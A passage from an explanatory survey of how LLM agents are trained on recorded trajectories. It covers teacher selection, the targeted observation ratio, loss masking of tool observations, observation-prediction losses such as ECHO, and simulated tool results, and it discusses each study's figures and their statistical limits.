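| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Claude had the highest score of its own and the weakest students, while DeepSeek had the lowest score and the strongest students. (Elsewhere the paper gives Claude's own score as 62.9%, which is still the highest.)

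Each student attempted each benchmark task three times, so 15.5% and 20.6% are about 41 and 55 successes out of 267. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be six or seven points, so these two scores alone don't establish a real difference. But the same two teachers also came first and last for the 8B student, and again for both students when Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller set of tasks.

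### The targeted observation ratio

Yang and colleagues think the difference comes from how often the teacher looks before it acts. DeepSeek often lists folders, reads files and checks intermediate results, where a more compact trajectory would go straight to the edits. To measure this, they divide a trajectory's commands into inspections, which only reveal something about the environment, and actions, which change or run something. The targeted observation ratio is the share of actions that follow an inspection of the same path:

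ratio = (actions with an earlier inspection of a matching path) / (all actions).

Listing a folder before creating a file in it counts as a match, and so does reading a script before running it. Looking at an unrelated file does not. Suppose an agent has to repair a script that converts a spreadsheet:

| Command | Kind | Earlier inspection of the same path? |
|---|---|---|
| Read src/convert.py | Inspection | – |
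| Edit src/convert.py | Action | Yes |
| Run src/convert.py | Action | Yes |
| Delete data/old.csv | Action | No |
| Read out/result.json | Inspection | – |

Two of the three actions have a matching inspection, so the ratio is 67%. The last command is a sensible check, but it doesn't raise the ratio because no action follows it. If the agent had skipped the first command, the ratio would be zero even if the repair had worked.

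The teachers' ratios were much lower than in this example: 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek took about 87% of its actions without a matching inspection, although 96% of its trajectories began with a turn that included some inspection. Some actions, such as installing a package, probably have no path to match.

Inspections plausibly help a student by putting the information the teacher acts on into the trajectory. A strong teacher can often guess where a file is or what it contains, but a weaker student that copies the guess lacks the knowledge behind it, like the model that imitates an expert in the two-box example. When the teacher looks first, the student can learn to get the information in the same way. Claude may have found it especially easy to guess in these tasks because it wrote them.

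### Testing the value of inspections

One set of tests used only DeepSeek's trajectories, which removes differences between teachers. DeepSeek attempted each of about 1,100 hard tasks five times, and Yang and colleagues chose among the successful attempts in different ways. The first three sets in the table cover the same tasks as one another.

| Successful attempts chosen | Ratio (%) | 8B student (%) | 32B student (%) |
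|---|---|---|---|
| High ratio | 14.3 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| Random | 13.5 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| Low ratio | 11.1 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| Shortest | 15.5 | 6.0 | 13.9 |
| Longest | 14.8 | 5.2 | 12.7 |

The first three rows are in the predicted order, but the high-ratio and low-ratio sets differ by only 2.8 points, or seven or eight successes out of 267. The last two rows don't fit the prediction, because both sets have a higher ratio than the set chosen for its high ratio, yet neither produced clearly better students than a randomly chosen set. The ratio is at best a rough guide to which trajectories to keep.

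Yang and colleagues found a larger effect when they applied the loss mask to all 8,100 DeepSeek trajectories. They masked every turn that contained only inspection commands, so the student was not trained to write those turns. It could still read the commands and the terminal's output in the context while learning the next action. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the 8B student's from 10.5% to 3.8%. Evidently the students needed practice in deciding to inspect, as well as seeing what the inspections found.

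This is good evidence that the inspection turns matter, but the test may exaggerate how much. Masking cut the number of trained turns per trajectory from 7.3 to 4.4. It also trained the student to act on information but not to collect it, which may be worse than learning from a teacher that rarely inspects. The masked 32B student did slightly worse than the one trained on Claude's trajectories.

A second masking test kept the number of trained turns constant at 6.5. Masking half of the targeted inspections reduced the 32B student's score to 17.2%, while masking the same number of untargeted ones reduced it only to 19.7%. Random masking gave 19.1%. The scores again followed the predicted order, but the gaps were small.

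Changing the teacher's behaviour may be the most useful test in practice. Yang and colleagues told Claude to inspect the environment thoroughly before changing anything, and had it redo the 8,100 tasks. Claude's ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the 32B student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%. Claude also completed more of the Stack Overflow tasks, 95.4% instead of 88.7%.

### Length, volume and style

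DeepSeek's trajectories are nearly twice as long as Claude's, so its students trained on about 59,000 turns, compared with 31,000 for Claude's. The number of turns doesn't explain the whole ranking, since Qwen3.5-Plus took more turns than GLM-5 but had a weaker 32B student. Among DeepSeek's successful attempts, the longest were no better as training data than the shortest.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the comparison on 1,700 tasks where none of the four teachers had received an error message. This tests whether DeepSeek's trajectories are useful because they show the agent recovering from mistakes.

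| Teacher | Turns per trajectory | 8B student (%) | 32B student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 4.9 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| GLM-5 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 19.1 |

DeepSeek's 32B student lost only 1.5 points compared with the full set, while the others lost between four and six, so recovering from errors can't be what made DeepSeek a good teacher. These 1,700 trajectories also produced a better 32B student than Claude's full set did (19.1% against 15.5%), with about 9,200 turns, less than a third as many. Unless DeepSeek's turns are more than three times as long as Claude's, the amount of text doesn't explain its advantage either.

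The teacher's style is harder to rule out as an explanation. The training loss, which measures how badly the student predicts the teacher's text, ended at 0.183 for DeepSeek and between 0.063 and 0.070 for the other three teachers. Yang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek was harder to imitate because the student had to change its behaviour more, and that this is a sign the student was learning something new. But the loss covers the analysis and plan in each turn as well as the commands, so what the student learned from DeepSeek could have little to do with inspections.

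The test that changed Claude's instructions best answers this objection because it kept the same teacher. But the new instruction presumably also made Claude's trajectories longer, so the test still changed two things. A cleaner experiment would have one teacher do the same tasks with and without inspections, then train students on equal numbers of tokens. Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence is fairly strong for inspections but weaker for this particular ratio.

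### Learning from failed attempts

Failed attempts could also be useful if students learn a way of working from trajectories. Yang and colleagues trained students on 2,500 failed DeepSeek trajectories. The 32B student reached 16.1%, slightly more than it did when trained on 8,100 successful Claude trajectories. The 8B student reached only 3.5%, one point above its score before training, so a small model may be less able to pick out the useful parts of a failure.

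Research on web agents suggests the same. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, collected 2,932 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4, of which 56% ended in a correct answer. They then trained Qwen3-8B on different selections of them and tested it on GAIA's general assistant tasks.

| Training set | Examples | GAIA score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,682 | 41.6 |
| Without the failures | 2,030 | 39.3 |
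| Random sample of everything | 2,030 | 36.5 |
| Without the mathematics examples | 3,441 | 39.9 |

At equal size, the set without failures did better than the random sample, so a successful trajectory seems to be more useful for training than an average one. But adding the failures back raised the score further. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can plan well and keep good notes before it gets the last step wrong. The differences are small, though. Each score is an average of eight runs, and the runs of the model fine-tuned on the full set had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the others varied as much, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Only the gap between the full set and the random sample is larger.

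### Mixing in examples without tools

The last row of the table shows the effect of removing reasoning-only data. Zhu and colleagues' training set included 241 solutions to mathematics problems with no tool calls, and the model scored 1.7 points lower without them. They conclude that the model learned a kind of reasoning from the mathematics that it did not learn from the web trajectories. This may be right, but the evidence is weak because the difference is half the margin of error.

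Developers of larger models nonetheless include such data. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web research, reports that fine-tuning on agent data alone made the model worse at interacting with its environment. Training on general and agent data together worked better than training on general data first and then on agent data.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a similar policy. M2's fine-tuning data includes examples with and without tools, so that the model can still reason when none are available. During reinforcement learning, MiniMax mixes reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks at every stage, and increases the share of agent and coding tasks later. MiniMax warns that training only on agent tasks can make a model lose other skills, and that training on one domain after another can undo earlier gains. The paper gives no figures for these effects.

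A model's existing reasoning ability can also interfere with training on agent trajectories. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 and fine-tuned it on the project's agent trajectories. Almost all its benchmark scores fell to zero. The model generated so much reasoning before its tool calls that it reached its limit of 64,000 output tokens before finishing the task.

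This doesn't contradict the case for mixing, because the model learned to reason first and act afterwards, the kind of sequence that worked less well for ZGCM-1. But it suggests that the form of the reasoning matters. A chain of thought written for a mathematics competition contains the whole solution in one block, so training on that format gives a model no examples of stopping to make an observation.

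### Turning reasoning problems into agent tasks

Developers have far more reasoning-only data than recorded trajectories, so many try to convert it into trajectories. The safest method is to keep the problem and discard the solution. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) did this with 163,000 mathematics problems, 35,000 coding problems and 32,000 software repairs. A fixed template presents each one as a terminal task, and a teacher model works on it in a real container. The teacher writes the thoughts and actions, and the container produces every observation.

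Pi and colleagues point out that the source problems were not designed for step-by-step interaction. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so the teacher has little reason to inspect anything. They therefore added tasks that a language model wrote specifically for the terminal. Training Qwen3-32B on the combined data raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 27.4%.

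The choice of tasks matters too. Yang and colleagues compared 15,000 trajectories on their Stack Overflow tasks with three samples of the same size from Pi and colleagues' purpose-written tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the teacher in every case. A 32B student scored 24.3% when trained on the Stack Overflow trajectories and between 17.2% and 19.9% when trained on the other three samples.

### Rewriting finished solutions

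A more ambitious method keeps the solution and inserts tool calls into it. *AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) started with written solutions to mathematics problems and used DeepSeek-V3 to replace the difficult calculations with code and predict the code's output. Luo and colleagues ran the code, tried again if it failed, and restored the original text if it kept failing. When the code worked, they replaced the predicted output with the real one and had another model check that the surrounding reasoning still made sense.

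The table shows how each repair affects Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on 20,000 examples. The scores are for two years of the AIME mathematics competition, and each row from the third onwards adds to the one above.

| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text solutions without code | 57.1 | 49.2 |
| Rewritten solutions, unrepaired | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| Consistent format | 47.4 | 40.1 |
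| Code that runs | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| Real outputs | 56.3 | 48.3 |
| Examples of fixing failed code | 58.6 | 50.8 |
| Loss mask on the outputs | 60.5 | 53.3 |

The unrepaired rewrites were far worse training data than the text they came from. Even when the rewrites had working code and real outputs, the model trained on them did slightly worse than one trained on plain text, although only the first model could run code during the test. It moved ahead only after Luo and colleagues added examples of an agent diagnosing an error and repairing its code. After reinforcement learning, its lead grew to 7.5 points on AIME 2024 and 10 points on AIME 2025.

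Successful solutions need not include that kind of recovery, so a rewriter can't count on finding it in the text. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a general weakness of "stitched" data, which is made by replacing parts of a finished chain of thought with tool calls. Such data leaves out the analysis that leads an agent to use a tool, the checks along the way and the changes of plan after a failure.

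One study fine-tuned two models on an existing stitched dataset and on trajectories that an agent had produced from start to finish. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B averaged 3.7% with the stitched data and 29.8% with the agent's trajectories, and its pass@32 rose from 22.2% to 72.9%. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 5.2% to 18.2%. The differences are large, but the two datasets came from different projects and probably differ in more than the stitching.

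*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to insert a tool call where the model needs one. The method started with 800 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed without tools. A stronger model wrote a tool query at a point in the failed reasoning, and Qwen3-4B then continued from there four times with the tool's result and four times without it. The method kept an example only if at least three of the continuations with the result succeeded and all four without it failed, which left 95 problems.

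This filter is strict but not perfect, because a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on its own would fail four times in a row 41% of the time (0.8⁴). But it tests whether the observation made a difference, which rewriting a successful solution can't do.

### What a rewriter must not invent

A rewriter can reword a solution or move a calculation into code, but it must not make up an observation. Suppose it receives the chain of thought that gives the elevation of the High Plains from memory, and it adds a Wikipedia search with the result "1,800 to 7,000 feet". The answer would be correct, but the search result would be the model's memory presented as tool output. The invented version would leave out the ambiguous page and the second search, and would show the student a tool that immediately confirms what the model already believed.

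A fabricated observation can pass a check of the final answer as easily as it passed the text-matching rule for weather questions. *TAC-CoT* (2026) relies on this check when its source data has no tool interactions. It has a model generate the complete trajectory, including the observations, and keeps it if the answer matches the reference. For web research, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* also requires the answer to rest on evidence that the agent retrieved rather than on knowledge from the model's training.

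Some researchers avoid the problem by adding or rewriting only the thoughts. *CacheRL* (2026) starts with recorded tool calls that have no explanations and uses GPT-5 to add the reasoning, leaving every call and result unchanged. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026) uses a second model to rewrite the thoughts in GPT-5's trajectories so that they are more varied, and also keeps the original calls, results and answers.

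The observations are then real, but the thoughts can still contain information the agent did not have yet. A rewriter that can read the whole trajectory might explain the first command by saying that the missing file is in the archive folder, which the agent found out three commands later. A student trained on that thought would learn to state the location before looking. To prevent this, the rewriter should receive only the part of the trajectory that came before the action it is explaining.

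## Whether to train on the environment's replies

Even when all the observations in a trajectory are real, a developer must decide whether to train the model to generate them. Yao and colleagues included observations in their 2022 fine-tuning, but most developers now exclude them with a loss mask. But two studies from 2026 report that agents perform better when the model also learns to predict the environment's replies.

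### What the mask does

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, illustrate the mask with an ALFWorld episode in which an agent finds a tray and picks it up. The table below shortens the episode, treats each word as one token and adds invented probabilities. During training, the model gives each token a probability based on everything before it. The token's loss is −log₂ of that probability, so a token with a 1-in-8 chance has a loss of 3. (Training software normally uses natural logarithms, which changes only the scale.)

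| Token | Kind | Mask | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find, tray | Task | 0 | – | – |
| check | Thought | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| table | Thought | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| search | Action | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| tray | Action | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| tray | Observation | 0 | 1/8 | 3 |
| visible | Observation | 0 | 1/16 | 4 |
| take | Action | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| tray | Action | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |

The training program averages the loss over the tokens with a mask of 1, which gives 9/6 = 1.5, and adjusts the weights to lower that average. The average excludes the words "tray visible", but they stay in the context, so the model still learns to write "take" after reading them.

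### The standard rule

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, gives the usual rule of computing loss only on tokens the model produced. (This is Luv Verma, not the Verma of the ALFWorld study.) Thoughts, tool calls and final answers get a mask of 1, while tool results, retrieved pages and the user's messages get 0. The main reason is that a model trained to write tool results may "hallucinate the environment", fabricating observations instead of calling the tool. The loss falls smoothly while this happens, so the developer gets no warning.

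Masks can also fail silently. According to Verma, the chat template for Qwen3.5 lacks the markers that a widely used training library needs to find the model's own text. The library then either reports an error or produces a mask of all zeros. If the mask is all zeros, the run continues but the model learns nothing. Verma recommends checking that the mask contains some ones and reading one masked example before training.

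Masking the environment's replies in supervised fine-tuning goes back to at least 2023. Two projects brought the practice into reinforcement learning for search agents in March 2025. *R1-Searcher* (2025) masked retrieved documents because the model isn't meant to generate them. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also masked them and measured the effect. Two months later, *ZeroSearch* (2025) repeated the comparison with a language model in place of the search engine. The table gives average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks, in per cent.

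| Study | Model | Observations masked | Not masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 | 34.3 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3 | 26.2 |
| *ZeroSearch* | Llama 3.2 3B | 36.1 | 34.5 |

The mask helped in all three comparisons, although the benefit varied a good deal. Later projects adopted the rule for similar reasons. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) argues that training on retrieved text uses up the model's capacity on imitating documents instead of learning when and how to search. *R-Search* (2025) masks the documents but trains on the evidence the model writes down after reading them. *FaithEyes* (2026) masks tool results during supervised fine-tuning. It also masks the first of two attempts when that attempt was deliberately wrong, so that the model doesn't learn to make a mistake before correcting it.

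In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes its own search results from memory, and masking them still improved performance. The usual explanation, that masking helps because the model didn't write the masked text, can't account for this result.

### Rewarding an observation or predicting it

The rule combines two separate decisions: whether to reinforce observations according to the reward, and whether to teach the model to predict them as text. Reinforcing them is a mistake because of how reinforcement learning works.

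Let E(oₜ₊₁ | cₜ, aₜ) be the probability that the environment returns a given observation after action aₜ in context cₜ. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product, over all its steps, of

π(aₜ | cₜ) × E(oₜ₊₁ | cₜ, aₜ).

Training can change the policy π, but not E, which depends on the terminal or the search engine. A small change in the weights therefore affects the expected reward only through π, and the best direction for that change is the average over attempts of

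R × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ),

where R is the attempt's reward and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The formula has no term for the observations. Without a mask, the training program adds one anyway.

Suppose two attempts run the same command and both get the reply "file not found", but one solves the task and the other fails. Unless the reply is masked out of the loss, training makes it more likely in the successful attempt and less likely in the failed one, even though it was correct both times. This distorts the model's predictions of the terminal's replies without improving its choice of command.

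Predicting observations is different because the loss, −log p(oₜ₊₁ | cₜ, aₜ), doesn't depend on the reward, so it always moves the model's probabilities towards what the environment returns. This might help the agent choose actions, since a model that can predict the result of a command has learned something about what the command does. It might also waste capacity on text the agent never needs to write. We can't settle this from the figures in Jin and colleagues and *ZeroSearch*, because both studies tested the mask on the reward-based loss.

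### Fine-tuning on both sides of the conversation

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested prediction during supervised fine-tuning. Let A be the set of tokens in the model's turns, including its thoughts, and O the set of observation tokens. Their loss is

L = (loss summed over A + λ × loss summed over O) / (|A| + λ|O|),

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of tokens and λ is the weight on observations. In the tray example, the six tokens in A have a total loss of 9 and the two in O have a total loss of 7:

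- λ = 0: (9 + 0) / (6 + 0) = 1.5
- λ = 1: (9 + 7) / (6 + 2) = 2

Setting λ to 0 gives the standard mask. At λ = 1, the model can also lower its loss by getting better at predicting "tray visible" after "search tray". The drawback is that each token in A then counts for 1/8 of the average instead of 1/6.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with λ = 0 and with λ = 1 on 50,000 terminal trajectories from Pi and colleagues' collection. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced all the trajectories, which contain 710 million tokens, about 45% of them observations. The team then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on 2,392 other terminal tasks, using a common method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each task and training favours those that score above the group's average. This stage put no loss on observations.

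The table gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in per cent. "Masked" means λ = 0 and "predicted" means λ = 1.

| Model and stage | pass@1, masked | pass@1, predicted | pass@16, masked | pass@16, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, after fine-tuning | 4.5 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 5.6 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 8B, after fine-tuning | 9.2 | 7.9 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 12.3 | 11.0 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

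After fine-tuning, training to predict observations had made little difference to the 4B model and slightly lowered the 8B model's scores. The benefit appeared only after reinforcement learning, when the 4B model did better both on single attempts and at solving tasks at least once in 16 attempts. The 8B model still scored lower on single attempts but solved more tasks at least once in 16.

The 8B model's lower pass@1 comes entirely from fine-tuning, since reinforcement learning raised both versions by the same 3.1 points. At pass@16, reinforcement learning added 4.5 points for the version trained to predict observations and cut 1.1 points from the other, which had become more reliable on a narrower set of tasks. Whether the gain at pass@16 makes up for the lower pass@1 depends on how the model is used. Solving a task once in 16 attempts is valuable if a test suite can pick out the attempt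 that worked, but much less so if the user sees only one attempt.

Giving observations a smaller weight had an intermediate effect on the 8B model. As the weight λ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, pass@8 after reinforcement learning rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%. Pass@1 fell from 12.3% to 11.4% at 0.05 and to 11.0% at both 0.25 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on 225 code-editing tasks in six programming languages, which were unlike anything in the training data. After reinforcement learning, the 4B model's pass@1 was 13.9% with prediction and 9.7% without. Before reinforcement learning, the version with prediction scored slightly lower, at 1.0% against 1.4%, so a better starting score can't explain the gain. The difference was smaller for the 8B model, which scored 14.2% with prediction and 12.7% without.

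### How much 89 tasks can show

At pass@16, the 8B model trained to predict observations leads the one trained with the mask by three tasks. Each version made 16 attempts at each of the 89 tasks, so pass@16 is the share of tasks it solved at least once. The version trained to predict observations solved 24 (27.0%), and the masked version solved 21 (23.6%). They had 19 solved tasks in common, which leaves five that only the first solved and two that only the second solved. If each of those seven tasks were equally likely to go to either version, a split at least this uneven would happen about 45% of the time.

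The 4B model's results are stronger. Its pass@1 scores correspond to about 102 successes compared with 80, out of 1,424 attempts each. The difference is about 1.5 points, and Zhang and colleagues' standard errors imply a margin of error of about 1.1 points. For code editing, the difference is 4.2 points, with a margin of about 1.8.

However, these margins account only for chance variation in the attempts, not for variation in the tasks or the trained models. Zhang and colleagues report one trained model for each combination of size and method. Reinforcement learning results can change with the random seed, so a few extra runs might shrink these gaps or reverse them. The evidence is enough to justify trying λ above 0 on a small model, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is or whether it would hold in a model of the size that companies deploy.

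### Why prediction might help later

Zhang and colleagues begin their explanation by comparing two gradients, one for the loss on the model's own tokens and one for the loss on the observations. Each gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to lower that loss. At the start of fine-tuning, the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, the similarity fell to about zero. From then on, learning to imitate the teacher's commands did not improve the model's predictions of what those commands would return.

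The masked models predicted terminal output less accurately than they had before fine-tuning. The models trained on both kinds of token improved, both on the fixed header that begins every reply and on parts that vary, such as error messages.

Training the agent to predict the environment's replies seems to have helped it keep more variety during reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the 8B model's average entropy per token was 0.779 with prediction and 0.716 without. The two versions were about equally certain of the first few tokens of a command, and most of the difference came later, in the options and file paths. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine. Successful attempts tried 128 megabytes of memory, then 512, then 1,024, which was enough. Zhang and colleagues found that sequence in none of the attempts they examined from the lower-entropy models.

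Entropy can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues raised the masked model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the unmasked model's. It solved no additional tasks, and none of its scores moved by more than 0.7 points, so the kind of variety evidently matters more than the amount.

A model also seems to lose the benefit if it goes on to train on actions alone. Another version learned only observations in its first pass through the data and only actions in its second. It saw as many observations as the jointly trained model, but after reinforcement learning its pass@16 was 16.9% at 4B and 23.6% at 8B, no better than the masked models. An 8B version that stopped predicting observations after the first 100 steps reached a pass@8 of 19.1%, compared with 23.6% for the version that continued.

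### Predicting observations during reinforcement learning

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) added prediction at the later stage so that the model could learn something from failed attempts. If every attempt at a task fails, all the scores equal the group's average and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded. But even a failed attempt contains real directory listings, error messages and test results.

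ECHO's loss keeps the two kinds of token apart:

L = GRPO loss on the model's tokens + λ × prediction loss on the observations.

The reward affects only the first term, so ECHO avoids the error of reinforcing observations. It needs no extra attempts and almost no extra computation, because the program already processes the observations as context. The prediction loss covers only the terminal's output. Shrivastava and colleagues left out the harness's warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorised within about 60 steps.

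They compared ECHO with plain GRPO from three starting points. The table gives pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with successes out of 445 attempts in brackets.

| Starting model | GRPO (%) | ECHO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7 (12) | 5.2 (23) |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.2 (23) | 10.8 (48) |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on about 15,000 expert trajectories | 7.6 (34) | 7.9 (35) |

ECHO roughly doubled the scores of the two models that had not learned from expert trajectories, but barely changed the score of the one that had. That model did improve on tasks like those in its training set, from 63.5% to 73.1%. Still, the results suggest that much of what a model gains from predicting terminal output is basic familiarity with terminals, which it can also get from expert trajectories.

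Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the same. On models already fine-tuned with the standard mask, ECHO's pass@1 was 5.9% at 4B, compared with 5.6% for plain GRPO, and 9.6% at 8B, compared with 12.3%. When they combined ECHO with their own method, the 4B model reached its highest pass@16, 20.2%, but the 8B model reached only 24.7%, compared with 27.0% using their method alone.

ECHO taught the models to predict the terminal's output. Shrivastava and colleagues measured this on trajectories from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, so the models couldn't do well just by predicting the results of their own typical actions. ECHO lowered Qwen3-14B's average loss on the terminal's output from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training and from 0.39 to 0.31 on a less familiar set, while plain GRPO barely changed it.

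The weight on prediction, λ, has to stay small. Values between 0.01 and 0.05 worked well, but performance stopped improving or got worse at 0.1. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into producing predictable output without making progress on the task. This can happen because the agent chooses the commands whose results it must predict, and dull commands have predictable results. Fine-tuning on a teacher's recorded trajectories avoids this risk because the commands are fixed, which may be part of why Zhang and colleagues could use a weight of 1.

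Shrivastava and colleagues also tried training without a reward. They let their best 8B model act on new tasks and trained it only to predict the terminal's replies. Its success rate rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 points on a set of mixed terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a third set. The gains required discarding attempts with invalid tool calls, and each figure is the best result from any point in the run, which makes the method look better than it is. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the results differed because Python errors usually show what needs fixing, whereas the third set relied more on system settings that the terminal doesn't display.

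Other researchers have looked for better ways to choose what the model predicts. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) also adds prediction to reinforcement learning, but selects examples by how uncertain the agent was about its action and adjusts the weight on prediction according to the reward. *Model What Matters* (2026) has the model predict only the parts of an observation that its later responses used. For example, if a page of search results contains one useful date, the model would learn to predict the date and not the advertisements.

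*ObsSpec* (2026) trains a separate model to predict observations in order to speed up reinforcement learning. The agent learns from the reward, while the second model trains on the same trajectories with the usual mask reversed, so that only observations contribute to the loss. This can't improve the agent's own understanding of its environment, but it also can't teach the agent to make up tool results. Zhang and colleagues' method and ECHO still carry that risk. Both studies mainly measured success in harnesses that insert the terminal's real output, so their scores are weak evidence of what the trained models would write in a harness without a stop sequence.

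### Whether the predictions have to be right

If agents improve because they learn what their actions do, training them on the wrong observations should remove the benefit. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tested this in two interactive text environments by replacing the true next observation with a realistic one that didn't match the action. The models' prediction accuracy was 15.3% to 61.6% lower than with the true observations, but they kept substantial gains over the original model. In another test, replacing the reward for accurate predictions with random numbers still raised pass@64.

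These results seriously weaken the claim that agents improve by learning the consequences of their actions, particularly when the evidence is a higher pass@k, because part of the benefit could come from any extra training that keeps the model's choices varied.

Zhang and colleagues' own controls are harder to interpret. When they paired actions with observations from other trajectories, the 8B model's pass@1 after fine-tuning was 3.7%, compared with 7.9% for correct pairs. Its entropy was almost the same for both, so variety alone did not make a good agent. But when they replaced the observations with unrelated system logs, pass@1 was also 7.9%. Plausible but wrong replies seem to mislead the model, while obviously irrelevant text does little harm.

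Neither control went through reinforcement learning, and before that stage, training on the correct observations gave no advantage over the standard mask either. The most informative missing experiment is therefore to apply the same reinforcement learning to the model trained on unrelated logs. If its pass@16 also rose to about 27%, the benefit would have little to do with learning what commands return.

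## Training on tool results written by a language model

Real tools are awkward to train with because they cost money, fail partway through a run and often exist only as a written description. Reinforcement learning for a search agent can require hundreds of thousands of requests, according to *ZeroSearch*. Some developers therefore have a second language model, the simulator, write the tool results. The agent still stops after each action and receives text it did not write, so it isn't making up its own observations. But no tool has run, and the simulator's reply may be false.

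### What the simulator sees

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from airline customer service. An agent requests the details of the customer nina_cho_7712, and a reasoning model in the paper's Simia system answers using some information the agent lacks.

| Information | Agent | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation so far | Yes | Yes |
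| Tool descriptions and the airline's rules | Yes | Yes |
| A reference trajectory | No | Yes |
| The format the reply must have | No | Yes |
| A real customer record | No | No |

The simulator writes that the reference trajectory doesn't include this request, then takes what it can from the reservation details it already has and makes up plausible data for the rest. The agent receives a complete record, with a New York address, a birth date in March 1990 and a regular membership, and has no way to distinguish it from one in a database.

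How accurate a simulator can be depends on the information it has. In the four-drawer puzzle, a simulator whose prompt gives the key's location can answer correctly each time the agent opens a drawer. Without that fact, it has to make up a location as the agent searches.

### Simia's training data and scores

For supervised fine-tuning, Simia's simulated agent doesn't pause for observations. A language model first discards incomplete or illogical "seed" trajectories from an existing set. GPT-5 or o4-mini then receives a seed, the tool descriptions and the rules, and in a single call writes a new task and its whole trajectory, including every thought, action and observation. A program repairs malformed tool calls and removes trajectories that use nonexistent tools. These checks cover structure, so they can't establish whether a real tool would have returned the same results. As usual, training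 excludes the observations from the loss.

| Domain | Seed trajectories | Simulated trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail customer service | About 5,000 | 90,000 |
| Command line, online shopping and web browsing | 668 | 15,000 |
| Office apps | 76 | 30,000 |

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives some of the models' average scores in per cent. The τ²-Bench scores cover its airline and retail tasks.

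| Model and benchmark | Before | Trained on seeds | Trained on simulated data | Then reinforcement learning in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-Bench | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-Bench | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, τ²-Bench | 36.9 | – | 58.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AgentBench | 31.2 | 36.4 | 41.6 | – |

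The 32B model beat GPT-4o, which scored 54.2%. But most of the advantage over the seeds probably comes from the amount of data, since the simulated datasets are 18 to almost 400 times larger. With equal amounts of data, the simulated trajectories did about as well as the seeds on OfficeBench and AgentBench and better on τ²-Bench. Even that comparison is confounded, because in some cases different models wrote the two sets. GPT-4 produced the seeds for AgentBench, for example, and a newer model's better decisions could make up for its invented observations.

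The reinforcement learning experiment compares simulated and real environments more directly. Qwen2.5-7B, already fine-tuned on simulated data, was trained on office tasks that use one app and then tested on tasks that use two or three. In the simulated version, o4-mini wrote the tool results and decided at the end whether the agent had succeeded.

| Training | Two apps (%) | Three apps (%) |
|---|---|---|
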